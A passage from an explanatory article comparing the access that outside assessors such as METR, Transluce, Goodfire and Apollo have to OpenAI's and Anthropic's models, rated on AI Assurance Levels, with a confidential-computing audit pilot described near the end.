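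METR will choose its own priorities within the training run and can examine versions of the model, samples of its behaviour and OpenAI's monitoring records. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on the two agreeing on its scope. Transluce has six weeks to check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, more than the 20 working days mentioned in AEF-1. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

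Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but the possibility of another offer from the company being assessed could still influence an assessor's owners.

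| Arrangement | Length or scope | What the assessor can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's swapped tests, 2025 | One round of tests | Released models, with some safeguards off | The testers were competitors |
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks for the report on AI research | Internal systems, data and staff | Anthropic can remove some kinds of information |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Material for that review | Needs permission to publish |
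| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training records and staff | Needs confirmation to publish what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | Model versions, behaviour samples and monitoring records | Narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models and alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | The inner workings of models | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

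The agreements don't provide employee-like access in the ordinary sense of the phrase. Mowshowitz welcomes them as valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow, but argues that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. He points out that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, called METR's assignment "extremely narrow" but considered the agreements a reasonable first step.

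Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, recalled that during his last week there he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and says nobody had a good answer. He and the other two dismissed researchers argue that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. All three are in dispute with the company, so their claims should be treated with some caution. But they worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, so they know better than most critics what an outsider needs to ask for.

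OpenAI says it developed the rules with input from the assessors and tried to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of their work. It also says it published the rules to encourage discussion of what the norms should be. This explains why a first phase might be cautious, but not why OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise.

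Amodei believes that good practices spread between AI companies because they help with recruitment. He writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then usually become more interested in the same practice. The September pledges complicate this theory. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within a day but had not matched its terms two months later. Since "employee-like access" has no agreed meaning, a job applicant could easily think both companies were offering the same thing.

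### How much assurance do these terms provide?

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which rise with how much an auditor can check directly. They give a rough way to compare the arrangements. The 2025 tests in which developers evaluated each other's models don't really fit on the scale, because each tester was a competitor rather than a third party.

OpenAI's four agreements and SecureBio's review are probably at level one, because each covers a limited question and the assessor relies heavily on what the company selects. METR's work at Anthropic is closer to level two, because its staff can explore internal systems independently and interview people. None of these arrangements comes near level three or four. A team of six with laptops may notice a careless omission, but a company determined to deceive them could keep the relevant discussion somewhere they would never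 look.

The levels describe what an auditor can conclude, but readers may be able to check much less. METR's November report is based on deeper access than any of the others, yet the public has to take more of it on trust. An evaluator's finances matter more when readers can't see all the evidence, so they have good reason to care that Anthropic doesn't pay METR.

Technology can reduce the trust some tests require. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, Brundage's institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused prompts from MLCommons' safety benchmark. Both sides first approved the test software, and the hardware confirmed that nobody had changed it. AVERI's encrypted prompts and Google's model then went into a sealed-off part of Google's computers. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This setup let AVERI run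 the test without getting a copy of the model and prevented Google from training the model on the questions.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested the model with its own secret prompts, which is a step towards Gujarat's repeat checks. But AVERI reported its findings to Google confidentially, and nobody published a safety score. Auditors also can't use the method to interview engineers or find out whether a manager ignored a warning.

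For that kind of work, a second assessor may be more useful than better encryption. A pooled fund or a government could pay another group to read the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report and say publicly whether it agrees with METR's conclusions. Anthropic would have to trust a few more people with its secrets, but its competitors would learn nothing new.
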